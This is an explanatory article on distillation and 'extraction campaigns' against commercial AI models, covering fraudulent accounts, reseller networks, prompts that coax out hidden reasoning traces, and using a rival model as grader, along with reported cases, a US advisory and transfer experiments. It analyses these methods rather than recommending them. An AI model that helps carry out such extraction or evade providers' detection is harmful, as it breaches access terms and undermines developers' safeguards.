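# Soft Theft of AI Capabilities: Copying a Rival's Model Without Taking Its Weights

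## What one AI lab can learn from another without taking its files

Soft theft means gaining the abilities of a rival's artificial intelligence (AI) model without copying the model itself. A company can train its own model on the answers a rival's model gives to customers. It can also hire the rival's researchers, read the rival's papers, or download models the rival has released. AI companies do most of these things routinely, and much of it is legal. The subject drew wide attention in February 2026, when Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, accused three Chinese labs of copying. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had collected over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

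### How companies make and sell a model

A modern AI model is a network of simple units, and the strength of each connection between them is a number called a weight. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly so that the model makes fewer mistakes. The trained weights contain what the model has learned, and anyone who has them and suitable hardware can run the model. The weights of today's leading models probably fill a file of several terabytes, according to Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (*Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, 2026).

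Developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, they feed it billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio, from which it picks up general patterns. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by an international panel of experts. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. They also use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model tries tasks and the training process adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. A program can often check attempts at mathematics or computer code, but a person or another model has to judge an essay or a piece of advice.

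The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. It rates pretraining as the stage that needs the most computing power, and the later stages as the ones that need the most human labour. Since early 2025, the later stages have also supplied a growing share of the improvement in models' capabilities. A lab can copy from a rival at these stages because fine-tuning and RL depend on good examples and good judgements, which the rival's model can provide.

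Most companies with leading models keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Business customers usually connect through an API (application programming interface), a paid interface through which outside software sends requests to the model and receives answers. The customer sees the text that comes back and little else. Many current models also write out intermediate text before the final answer, working through the problem step by step. This text is called a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. It makes valuable training material, since a student model can learn from the steps as well as from the result. For that reason developers now mostly hide or summarise it. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models at the research institute Ai2, thinks that fear of copying is the likely reason Google stopped showing the traces of its Gemini models, as he wrote in Interconnects' *How much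 does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*

Customers also accept terms of service, which at the large US labs generally forbid using the API to create competing language models. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Lambert observes that the labs have largely not enforced this rule. Before the recent Chinese cases, he knew of only one prominent instance in which a lab had restricted corporate accounts over it. Some companies also limit access by country. Anthropic, for example, offers no commercial access to Claude in China.

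Other developers publish their models' weights. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model within the terms of its licence, and can see its reasoning traces in full. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

### What counts as soft theft

Soft theft means gaining a rival's AI capabilities without taking its weights, code or files, by means that are lawful or of unsettled legality. It is not a legal term, so calling something soft theft does not determine whether a court would punish it. The legal stakes of copying a model through its answers depend on how the copier got access and which contractual or statutory limits applied, according to *The Law of Knowledge Distillation* (2026).

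Many people in the field reject the word "theft". Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, points out that the copier never enters the developer's internal systems and that the model remains a black box to it. Copiers often breach the terms of service, but Sokhansanj argues that if every such breach counted as theft, the concept would have "no limiting principle".

The companies that complain of copying use narrower terms and define them differently. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) defines "illicit distillation" as a covert, industrial-scale campaign to extract a model's capabilities and replicate them elsewhere without authorisation. OpenAI prefers "adversarial distillation", which its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* defines as the systematic and unauthorised use of one model's outputs or reasoning to help train,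 reproduce or improve another. OpenAI's definition requires neither secrecy nor large scale. A small company that repeatedly broke the terms of service under its own name would fall outside Anthropic's definition but probably inside OpenAI's. Lambert would rather call the Chinese labs' conduct "jailbreaking or abuse", so that ordinary distillation does not get a bad name.

### The channels

Capability passes from one lab to another through a model's outputs, through people, and through publications and open models.

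Distillation means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). Companies routinely do this with their own models. Google's Gemini Flash models, for instance, are cheaper and faster students of larger Gemini models. An extraction campaign is organised, large-scale querying of a competitor's model to collect training data for distillation, usually against the competitor's terms and through disguised accounts. Toner told the senators that distillation cannot be used to steal a model wholesale, because it works only as one part of a larger training process. It can let a developer speed up or skip some phases of that process.

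Toner uses the term "algorithmic secrets" for the private insights behind a model, such as its design, the order of its training steps and small pieces of practical know-how. Such a secret may be only a sentence or two long, and researchers often carry them in their heads from one employer to the next. Contracts and trade-secret law can restrict the disclosure of specific information, but according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), they do not stop tacit expertise and general methods from spreading as people change jobs.

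Developers willingly share capability when they publish research or release open-weight models. A paper can explain a method to every competitor at once, and an open-weight model gives them a working example to study, modify or use to train their own models.

In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, identifies three main ways for a lab with less computing power than the leaders to make up the difference. The lab can improve its own algorithms and data faster than the leaders do, replicate their innovations, or train on the outputs of their models. Only independent improvement gives it a chance of overtaking them. Replication and training on outputs, the two routes that soft theft covers, mainly help it catch up.

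### What soft theft is not

Weight theft means copying a model's weights from a developer's systems without permission. The thief gets a complete model they can run and modify, without hiring a research team, spending months developing it or paying for the computing needed to train it. Security specialists therefore generally treat the weights as the most important thing for a leading AI company to protect.

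Stealing documents also means taking files, though not the model itself. Toner gives three examples. In 2023 an attacker got into OpenAI's internal communication channels and extracted information about how the company develops its technology. In January 2026 a jury found Linwei Ding guilty of taking large volumes of confidential material from Google while he worked there, much of it about Google's AI chips. In April 2026 hackers seized four terabytes of data from Mercor, a company that supplies training datasets to leading US labs. A departing researcher may remember the same information that such files contain, and the difference is then in how the information left the company.

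Ordinary learning from a competitor is harder to distinguish from soft theft, partly because soft theft includes some lawful conduct. Suppose a lab notices that a rival's coding assistant sells well and decides to build one. It has learned what to build, but it still has to do the work. The label "soft theft" fits better when what the lab gets from its rival replaces much of that work, as when it trains on the rival's answers instead of examples it would have paid experts to write, but the difference is one of degree. Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* compares distillation to a student who attends a professor's public lectures, takes careful notes and later builds a condensed course from them. Few people would call that student a thief. The student would be harder to defend if they sent thousands of note-takers under false names and their course competed with the professor's.

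### Five test cases

The following cases differ in what passes between the labs, in how it passes and in whether the owner agreed.

1. A lab trains its model on millions of a rival's answers, which it obtained through false accounts.
2. A start-up with an honest account uses a rival's model to grade its own model's answers.
3. A researcher changes employer and rebuilds a method from memory.
4. A lab trains on the outputs of an open-weight model whose licence allows it.
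5. An employee downloads the weights.

Case 1 is the extraction campaign, and its reported scale has grown quickly. In September 2026 Anthropic described campaigns by seven labs based in China. It attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to one of them, Alibaba, roughly nine times the total it had reported for three labs in February. A month later, *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) estimated that new methods had cut the harvested data by around 90 to 99%. These counts and attributions come from Anthropic's own records, and Anthropic competes with the labs it accuses. The case only partly fits the definition of soft theft, because Anthropic says the networks behind such campaigns open accounts with stolen credit cards and login credentials. That is clearly illegal, but it is still unsettled whether training a model on the harvested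 data is legal.

In case 2 the start-up uses a real account and pays its bill. It collects scores from the rival's model, which can serve as the reward in RL and so push its own model towards answers that the rival's model rates highly. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with OpenAI, said under cross-examination in 2026 that it is "standard practice" to use other AIs to validate one's own. Mondaq's *Understanding AI distillation in the trade secret context* recounts that he also admitted xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models. Musk had an obvious reason to present the practice as normal, but Lambert also thinks it very likely that most start-ups and research groups with fewer resources than xAI have distilled from Claude, GPT or Gemini models to some degree. Lambert knows the practice first-hand, because his own institute trains its Olmo models partly on the outputs of closed models.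 Extraction campaigns can involve grading too. Anthropic reported in February that DeepSeek had used Claude to score answers against set criteria. Cases 1 and 2 can therefore involve the same technique and differ in whether the company got access honestly.

Case 3 happens whenever one lab recruits from another, which is often. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes companies paying repeatedly to recruit or retain the same small circle of people, and projects stalling when those people leave. The researcher in this case takes no document, and it may be impossible, even for the researcher, to separate the old employer's method from general skill.

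Case 4 uses the same technique as case 1, but with the owner's permission. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) counts it as "authorized distillation", alongside distillation inside a single company. The Forum is an industry body for developers of the most advanced models, so the companies most worried about copying accept this case as legitimate. Large firms also commonly do it. According to Interconnects, the US chipmaker Nvidia trained its latest Nemotron models in large part on the outputs of Chinese open-weight models. It would be strange to call this theft of any kind, but the case is included here because it shows how much of the objection to case 1 concerns access and consent.

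Case 5 is weight theft, and is here for comparison.

### An advantage passes and no file goes missing

In case 5 the owner loses exclusive control of a file. In cases 1 to 4 nobody copies a file without the owner's permission, though in case 4 others may hold the weights because the owner released them. This is true even of aggressive campaigns. The operators whom OpenAI caught in the summer of 2026 manipulated their exchanges with its models to bring out reasoning that OpenAI meant to keep hidden, but they did not break its encryption or compromise a database. At least some of the conduct in these four cases is also permitted. A licence allows case 4, people are generally free to change jobs and take their skills with them, and labs have seldom enforced the contract term that bears on case 2.

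Yet a lab that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model may find that a competitor has reached similar results, in some areas, for the price of API access or a few salaries. How often this happens is disputed. Anthropic says the rapid advances of the Chinese labs depend "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models. Toner thinks distillation is unlikely to be the only or even the main reason Chinese developers are so close behind US companies, and says public information does not show how large its role is.

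AI companies can try to lock up their models' weights, but they can't lock up the answers, because they sell them. Many of the measures that would stop a copier would also flag legitimate customers, as Toner warned the senators, and Lambert expects that no leading lab will risk giving up its API anytime soon.

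## How distillation works and how it is done at scale

Most distillation today needs little more than the text that an API customer receives. The original method used the probabilities that a model calculates before it produces each word, and companies mostly keep those probabilities private.

### Matching the teacher's probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, from a vocabulary that often holds more than 100,000 tokens. At each step it gives every token a score, converts the scores into probabilities, and picks the next token according to those probabilities. Ordinary training text shows only which token came next, while the teacher's probabilities also show which other tokens would have been reasonable.

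Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trained a small model to match these probabilities. They first softened them with a setting called temperature. *Self-Knowledge Distillation with Progressive Refinement of Targets* (2020) gives the formula, which in slightly simpler notation is:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, pᵢ is its probability, T is the temperature, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A temperature of 1 gives the ordinary probabilities. A higher temperature brings them closer together, so less likely tokens have more influence on the student's training.

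Suppose a student model has a vocabulary of only three words, "coffee", "tea" and "shoe", and must complete the sentence "She poured some milk into her". It already gives "coffee" the highest probability, but it gives "tea" no higher a probability than "shoe".

| | coffee | tea | shoe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's score | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Teacher's probability at T = 1 | 87.9% | 11.9% | 0.2% |
| Teacher's probability at T = 2 | 70.5% | 25.9% | 3.5% |
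| Student's score | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Student's probability at T = 1 | 96.5% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Student's probability at T = 2 | 78.7% | 10.7% | 10.7% |

Training needs a single number, the loss, that falls as the student improves. The usual choice is the cross-entropy, H(p, q) = −Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ, where p is the target and q is the student's probability. Hinton and his colleagues got good results from a weighted average of two such terms:

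L = α · T² · H(teacher at T, student at T) + (1 − α) · H(correct word, student at T = 1)

The weight α balances copying the teacher against predicting the real text. The factor T² compensates for higher temperatures, which shrink the first term's effect on the student by roughly that amount.

Suppose the next word in the real text was "coffee". The second term is then −log 0.965, or about 0.036, close to its minimum of zero, so ordinary training would correct almost nothing. The cross-entropy with the teacher is 0.829, compared with 0.714 if the student matched the teacher exactly. (With equal weights, the whole loss is 0.5 × 4 × 0.829 + 0.5 × 0.036, or about 1.68.) To bring the student closer to the teacher, training raises the student's score for "tea" and lowers its score for "shoe". The student thus learns that people put milk in tea, even though "tea" never appears in the sentence.

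A company can do this easily with its own models because it can see all the scores, which an outsider usually can't. Lambert writes in Interconnects that APIs do not expose the information that the technical form of distillation requires. Some expose part of it. *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that APIs that return probabilities typically do so for only the top 5 or 20 tokens.

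Hiding the rest of the scores may protect a model less than it seems to. Nie and colleagues trained a very small version of Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight model, on school mathematics, then tried to transfer the improvement to a copy without that training. The top-scoring tokens alone transferred 12% of the improvement and the full set of scores 56%, while written-out solutions, which are what an API sells, transferred 96%. The student started from the same base model as the teacher, which someone copying Claude or GPT could not arrange, so the percentages may not hold for commercial models.

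### Training on answers and reasoning traces

To train on sampled answers, the copier writes or collects prompts that exercise a skill, such as fixing faulty code. It sends them to the teacher, discards the poor answers, and fine-tunes the student to predict the remaining ones token by token. The loss for each answer is the sum of −log q over its tokens, where q is the probability the student assigns to each token, so the copier doesn't need the teacher's probabilities.

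One answer carries less information than a full set of probabilities, but many answers together carry much of the same information. If the copier gave the teacher the milk sentence 1,000 times, it would get "coffee" about 879 times, "tea" about 119 times and "shoe" about twice. In practice a copier would rather use its queries on thousands of different prompts, and the student learns the general pattern from the answers.

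AI researchers often call the result synthetic data. Lambert describes most of this work as rather benign: a lab pays to use a strong model to process and refine its existing text, then keeps a small amount of high-quality material. The work also takes skill, and researchers have seen many cases where a particular teacher's outputs unexpectedly made the student worse.

Training on reasoning traces works the same way, except that the student learns to write out the reasoning before the answer. This matters most for hard problems such as competition mathematics questions, where the answer may be a single number and training on that number alone teaches the student little about solving other problems.

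Because the leading developers hide or summarise the original reasoning traces, copiers look for substitutes. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes copiers who ask for step-by-step reasoning as part of the visible answer. Others submit a draft chain of reasoning and ask the model to criticise and improve it. The text they collect may differ from the model's hidden reasoning, but it can still be useful for training. The Forum acknowledges that each method also has harmless uses. A mathematics student, for example, might ask a chatbot to show its working.

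### Using the teacher as judge and task-writer

In reinforcement learning (RL), the student model has to generate its own attempts. Lambert notes that this takes most of the computing in RL and that a lab cannot substitute another model's text. A copier can still use a rival's model to judge the attempts.

Suppose the student writes four replies to a customer's complaint. The copier sends them to the teacher with a rubric, a list of criteria such as accuracy and tone, and gets back scores of 3, 5, 5 and 9 out of 10. Training makes replies like the fourth more likely and replies like the first less likely. The student improves without seeing a reply that the teacher wrote. The copier can also save the scores and use them to train a separate grading model, which it can run as often as it likes. If the copier asks the teacher to explain each score, it also gets reasoning data.

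The Frontier Model Forum describes a variant without explicit scores. The copier sends the same prompts to the teacher and the student, trains a third model, called a discriminator, to tell their answers apart, and then rewards the student for answers that the discriminator can't distinguish from the teacher's.

The teacher model can also write training tasks. RL requires many varied tasks, preferably ones that a program can check, such as a coding problem with a set of tests. A copier can ask a strong model for thousands of these and train its own model on them. According to Anthropic, some distillers generate tens of thousands of unique tasks for this purpose.

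An ordinary API can supply everything described here except the full probabilities and the original hidden traces, but the terms of service usually forbid rival labs from training a competing model on any of it.

### The campaigns Anthropic reported in February 2026

Anthropic's February disclosure shows several of these methods in use together. The company attributed the following activity to three Chinese labs:

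| Lab | Exchanges with Claude | What the lab sought | Evidence Anthropic cited for the attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading against rubrics, and politically safe answers to sensitive questions | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, data analysis, computer use and vision | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
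| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, and the use and coordination of tools | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted the company's public product plans |

An agent here is a model that carries out a task over many steps, for example by running programs and reading the results. Anthropic also compared internet addresses across accounts, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic expressed high confidence in all three attributions. This evidence is more specific than a resemblance between two models' answers, but Anthropic described it without publishing the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check the match.

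To get reasoning data, DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. Lambert doubts that DeepSeek used the grading in a live RL run, because it had spread its access widely. He regards 150,000 exchanges as a small experiment, probably by one team that much of the company did not know about.

He takes the other two campaigns more seriously. If each exchange was 10,000 to 25,000 tokens long, Moonshot and MiniMax together would have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, and DeepSeek under 4 billion. His institute fine-tuned its Olmo 3 model on about 20 billion. Anthropic could not say precisely how much the labs had gained, although its representative Klein told Fox News that the gains were "substantial".

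MiniMax was still collecting Claude's outputs when Anthropic detected its campaign. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. MiniMax had probably built its system so that it could switch teacher models by changing a setting. The switch also suggests that MiniMax wanted the newest model's abilities in particular, not merely a cheap supply of text.

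### Why a single account looks ordinary

The three counts total about 16.55 million exchanges, or about 690 for each of the roughly 24,000 accounts. Anthropic did not say how long the campaigns lasted, but over three months each account would average seven or eight exchanges a day, fewer than many programmers have with a coding assistant.

Accounts differed widely from this average, though. Anthropic wrote that Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts, so they must have averaged at least 3,400 exchanges each. That is still a plausible number for a business customer.

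The prompts look ordinary too. Anthropic's approximate example, which an office worker could have written, asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and support its findings with complete reasoning. Anthropic became suspicious when it saw tens of thousands of variations on the same request across hundreds of coordinated accounts. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent traffic in synchronised patterns. A company can detect these signs only by comparing accounts.

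The labs generally reach Claude through resellers, known in China as "transfer stations", because Anthropic does not sell access there. A reseller spreads requests over many accounts and several cloud platforms, and replaces the accounts that get banned. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated requests. Those other requests come from real people. Lawfare reports that the market also serves professors, students, software developers and hobbyists, who may pay 70 to 90% less than the official price. Traffic from a transfer station therefore shows that someone is evading the rules, but not that a lab is training on the answers.

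### The US agencies' advisory

On 8 September 2026, three US agencies took up the accusation in a joint cybersecurity advisory. They were the FBI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the agency that helps to protect civilian government networks from hackers. They named six companies that they said had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies also recommended countermeasures to US companies.

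The agencies went into unusual detail about which models each company had used:

| Company | Period | US models listed | What they helped to train |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Claude 3.7, Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1; Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews; GPT-4, GPT-4o, "GPT-4 Mini", "GPT-4 Nano" and GPT-5; Grok 4 | R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot AI | Since at least mid-2025 | Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5, Opus 4.1 and Fable 5; GPT-3, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-5, its Codex and Pro versions, and GPT-oss-20b; Gemini 2.5 Pro, Flash and Flash-Image; Nano Banana; Grok Code Fast-1 | Kimi-K2 and Kimi-K3 |
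| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude 4, Opus and Sonnet; GPT-5 | Qwen models |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude Code, Sonnet 4 and Opus; Gemini 1, 2.5 Pro and 3 Pro | M2 |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5; several versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 | Step 4 |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | Step-by-step reasoning |

SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that the agencies offered no direct evidence that the Chinese government directed the distillation campaigns. The agencies attributed the campaigns to the companies and inferred that the government was aware of them.

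Several entries in the lists do not fit the release dates. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, Sonnet 4 in May, Opus 4.1 in August and Sonnet 4.5 in September. The Gemini 2.5 previews came out in the spring of 2025, Grok 4 in July and GPT-5 in August. Of the twelve models listed for DeepSeek, only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps "GPT-4 Mini", if that means GPT-4o mini, were released before R1. DeepSeek cannot have used the others to train the original R1 or V3.

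The agencies may have meant later versions. DeepSeek released an updated V3 in March 2025 and an updated R1 in May, and kept releasing models under the V3 name for the rest of the year. That would explain most of the Claude and Gemini entries, but not how DeepSeek could have distilled Sonnet 4.5, released in late September, during a period that ended in mid-2025. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, both released in August, fit that period only if "mid-2025" is read loosely.

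The agencies' account also has smaller problems. MiniMax released M2 in October 2025, a few weeks before Google released Gemini 3 Pro, so only a later version of M2 could have learned from it. Moonshot's list includes both Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and Nano Banana, two names for the same model. It also includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025 under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Moonshot could download that model and train on its outputs without disguising an account or breaching OpenAI's API terms. The agencies also mention that MiniMax staff used Claude Code for internal software development, which may break Anthropic's access rules but is not in itself distillation.

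The agencies call DeepSeek's well-known cost figure of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of distilled data. That figure comes from the technical report on the original V3, which predates Claude 3.7. Data from Claude 3.7 or later models therefore cannot have reduced the cost, though data from earlier GPT models could have. Just Security reports that in 2024 Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. This supports the accusation that DeepSeek was collecting data before R1, but does not show how much of it went into V3.

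The campaigns could still have happened despite these errors. The agencies may have listed every US model they could connect with a company and then attached the company's best-known products. But the general finding of large-scale collection is more credible than the claim that a particular American model was used to train a particular Chinese one.

### What Chinese documents describe

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from American companies that compete with the accused labs, or from the US government. Reuters instead reviewed more than 300 academic papers, patents, corporate disclosures, job advertisements and government documents written by Chinese organisations. AsiaOne carried the resulting article in November as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

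Some of the papers describe the method openly. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with GPT-4o mini, and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples to train a Qwen model further. Alibaba's own researchers reported in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored the responses before training smaller Qwen models on them. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the food-delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to write plans for coordinating several AI agents on programming problems, and trained a smaller model to organise such work.

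Distillation is attractive because a Chinese team can pay once for an American model's answer to a difficult question and then reuse it in training as often as it likes, a former Alibaba engineer told Reuters. Reuters also found that companies had built software to automate the process and hired specialist workers to prepare the material. Government documents encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but do not instruct companies to distil American models.

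This is good evidence that Chinese researchers train models on the outputs of American models, since they said so in print. It is weaker evidence for the more serious accusations, because the 10,750 examples used in one paper are far fewer than the 13 million exchanges in the alleged campaign, and openly published work does not show that anyone used false accounts.

### The replies

The accused companies have said little. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded to Fox News when it reported the February accusations. After the September advisory, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (Stan, 2026) found no public rebuttal from any of the six. Alibaba, Meituan and Shanghai Jiao Tong University did not respond to Reuters. This silence proves little, because a company facing possible sanctions has good reasons to say nothing, although the companies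 could easily have started a denial by pointing to the mismatched dates.

Chinese officials have replied, mostly in general terms. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, told Washington to stop making unfounded accusations and credited China's progress to technological self-reliance. Stan notes that the foreign ministry did not address the allegations against individual companies. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that the commerce ministry called distillation a common and neutral technique. The ministry also accused the United States of a double standard and threatened countermeasures if it used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese firms.

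The double standard refers to the ministry's claim in July that many American AI companies had distilled Chinese models, quoted in CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). Some certainly have, including Nvidia. But the leading Chinese labs publish many of their models' weights, often under licences that allow distillation, so the comparison holds for the technique but not for the use of false accounts.

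Chinese officials were a little more flexible in private. At meetings in Chengdu in July, US Commerce Department officials warned that collecting a model's outputs could in some cases amount to intellectual-property theft. A US official told Reuters that the Chinese side defended distillation as standard practice but said it was open to acting in cases that did amount to theft. The Chinese side made no concrete commitments.

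### Is distillation the "core" of the Chinese labs' strategy?

The agencies' boldest claim is that distillation is the core of how the six companies develop AI, not just a supplement. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. A US official made a similar claim to Reuters, that industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap.

The size and sophistication of a campaign are weak evidence that distillation is core to a lab's model. They show how much data the lab collected and how badly it wanted it, but not what else went into the model or how much worse the model would have been without the rival's answers. The one DeepSeek campaign that Anthropic measured in February was small. The labs also have to pretrain their models and run RL on their own chips, and Lambert judges from their published research that their RL systems are excellent.

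Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters that distillation was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Beren (2026) accepts in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* that data from leading models gives a student a very good start in reasoning, but thinks it is far from the main driver of the Chinese labs' progress. Distilled data also doesn't have to come from an American company. Lambert observes in *How distillation is used today* that the best open-weight models are now strong enough to serve as teachers in place of Claude or GPT.

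The answer may also differ between companies. The agencies use the word "core" for both DeepSeek and Alibaba. Anthropic's February count recorded 150,000 exchanges for DeepSeek, and Anthropic later attributed over 151 million in three months to Alibaba. The description is more plausible for Alibaba, but the number of exchanges does not show what share of Qwen's training they supplied.

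## How much capability distillation carries over

A rival's answers can help a copier in three ways. The student model may score higher on a test, the answers may account for much of the lab's overall progress, or the student may outperform its teacher. Researchers can run experiments to measure how much test scores improve. Nobody outside the Chinese labs can observe how their models would have turned out without American data, so the dispute over their progress relies on less direct evidence.

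### Full reasoning traces against summaries

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published experiments on how much a copier loses by getting only a summary of a model's reasoning.

Anthropic trained student models on the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and tested them on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. A model solves a problem if its change to the code passes the project's tests. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports that the student trained on full traces scored 80.4% and the one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. The student trained on summaries failed 43 more problems, an increase of 44%.

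The paper doesn't name the student model or give its score before training, so we can't tell how much the student learned from Claude. The summaries alone provided nearly four fifths of the benefit of the full traces if the student started at 40%, but only about a sixth if it started at 70%. The problems also come from public code, so the student may have seen some of them in pretraining, which would raise both scores but would not explain the gap between them.

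OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes a cybersecurity experiment. The teacher was an "Astra-class" model, comparable to OpenAI's flagship, according to the Japanese news article *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026). OpenAI had the teacher do programming and defensive security work. It then trained two copies of the same student, one on the teacher's full traces and the other on the summaries that users can see, and gave both a light round of RL. OpenAI tested the students on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can exploit known flaws in programs such as those used in web browsers, and on SEC-bench Pro, another test of security skills.

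| Test | Training | Student trained on summaries | Student trained on full traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Distillation only | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench | Distillation, then RL | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Distillation only | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Distillation, then RL | 30.6% | 38.4% |

Training on the full traces helped in all four comparisons, but RL could make up for their absence. With RL, the student trained on summaries scored 30.6% on SEC-bench Pro, compared with 13.3% for the student trained on full traces without RL.

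These scores come from the setting with the highest reasoning limit, about 520,000 tokens. With a limit of about 16,000 tokens, the order on ExploitBench reversed after RL. The student trained on summaries scored 18.0%, and the one trained on full traces scored 13.6%. A student trained on long traces probably writes long traces itself and reaches the limit before it finishes. The copier also has to pay for the extra tokens every time it runs the model.

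OpenAI is still testing other student models and training methods. So far, the two companies' results support only the conclusion that hiding the original reasoning makes copying less effective on coding and security tests. They do not show that a copier who sees only summaries learns little.

### How gains depend on the examples and the student

In *s1: Simple test-time scaling*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested the student model before training and varied the number of training examples. They collected about 59,000 questions, many in mathematics, and obtained a reasoning trace and an answer for each from Google's Gemini. They then fine-tuned a Qwen model with 32 billion weights on different subsets of this data. One of their tests was the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students that has 30 problems across two papers.

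| Examples used for training | Score | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 8 |
| 1,000 chosen at random | 36.7% | 11 |
| 1,000 chosen for quality, difficulty and variety | 50.0% | 15 |
| All 59,000 | 53.3% | 16 |

The student solved four more problems when its training examples were carefully selected than when they were chosen at random. Adding the remaining 58,000 examples let it solve only one more, which could easily be chance. The student was trained on a great deal of mathematics in pretraining, so the traces probably taught it to use that knowledge at greater length more than they taught it new mathematics. Teaching a skill that the student lacks altogether may take far more examples.

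How much capability carries over also depends on the student model. In its 2025 technical report on R1, DeepSeek described training several smaller open-weight models on the same 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning traces from R1. On the 2024 AIME, a student with 1.5 billion weights scored 28.9%, one with 32 billion scored 72.6%, and R1 itself scored 79.8%. The larger student came close to R1 because it was more capable before the training.

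Results also depend on how the copier uses the teacher. When Alibaba trained a small Qwen3 model on answers written by a larger one, the student reached 55.0% on the same examination. After further training on its own attempts, guided by the larger model's probabilities for each token, it reached 74.4%. This further training took about a tenth of the computing that RL required. An outsider lacks the teacher's probabilities but can still have it grade the student's attempts, which is one reason a count of copied answers can understate what a copier has gained.

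### Whether a student can pass its teacher

R1's students all scored below R1 on this exam, but a student can do better than its teacher if the copier selects the answers. Suppose a teacher solves a type of programming problem 60% of the time. The copier asks for four answers to each problem, runs the tests and keeps one that passes. If the attempts are independent, the copier gets a correct answer to about 97% of the problems (1 − 0.4⁴). The student then trains only on correct answers and may learn to be right more than 60% of the time. This works much less well for essays or advice, which no program can check. A copier can also take each skill from whichever model is best at it, or continue with RL after the teacher's answers stop helping.

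Lambert writes in Interconnects that Anthropic's smaller model, Claude Sonnet, was for a time ahead of the larger Claude Opus, and he attributes much of this to good distillation from internal versions of Opus. He therefore thinks distillation could take Chinese models past the American frontier, though he considers this unlikely. The example shows that a student can surpass a teacher from the same family. It is weaker evidence of what a rival lab could achieve, because Anthropic could use everything its own models produced.

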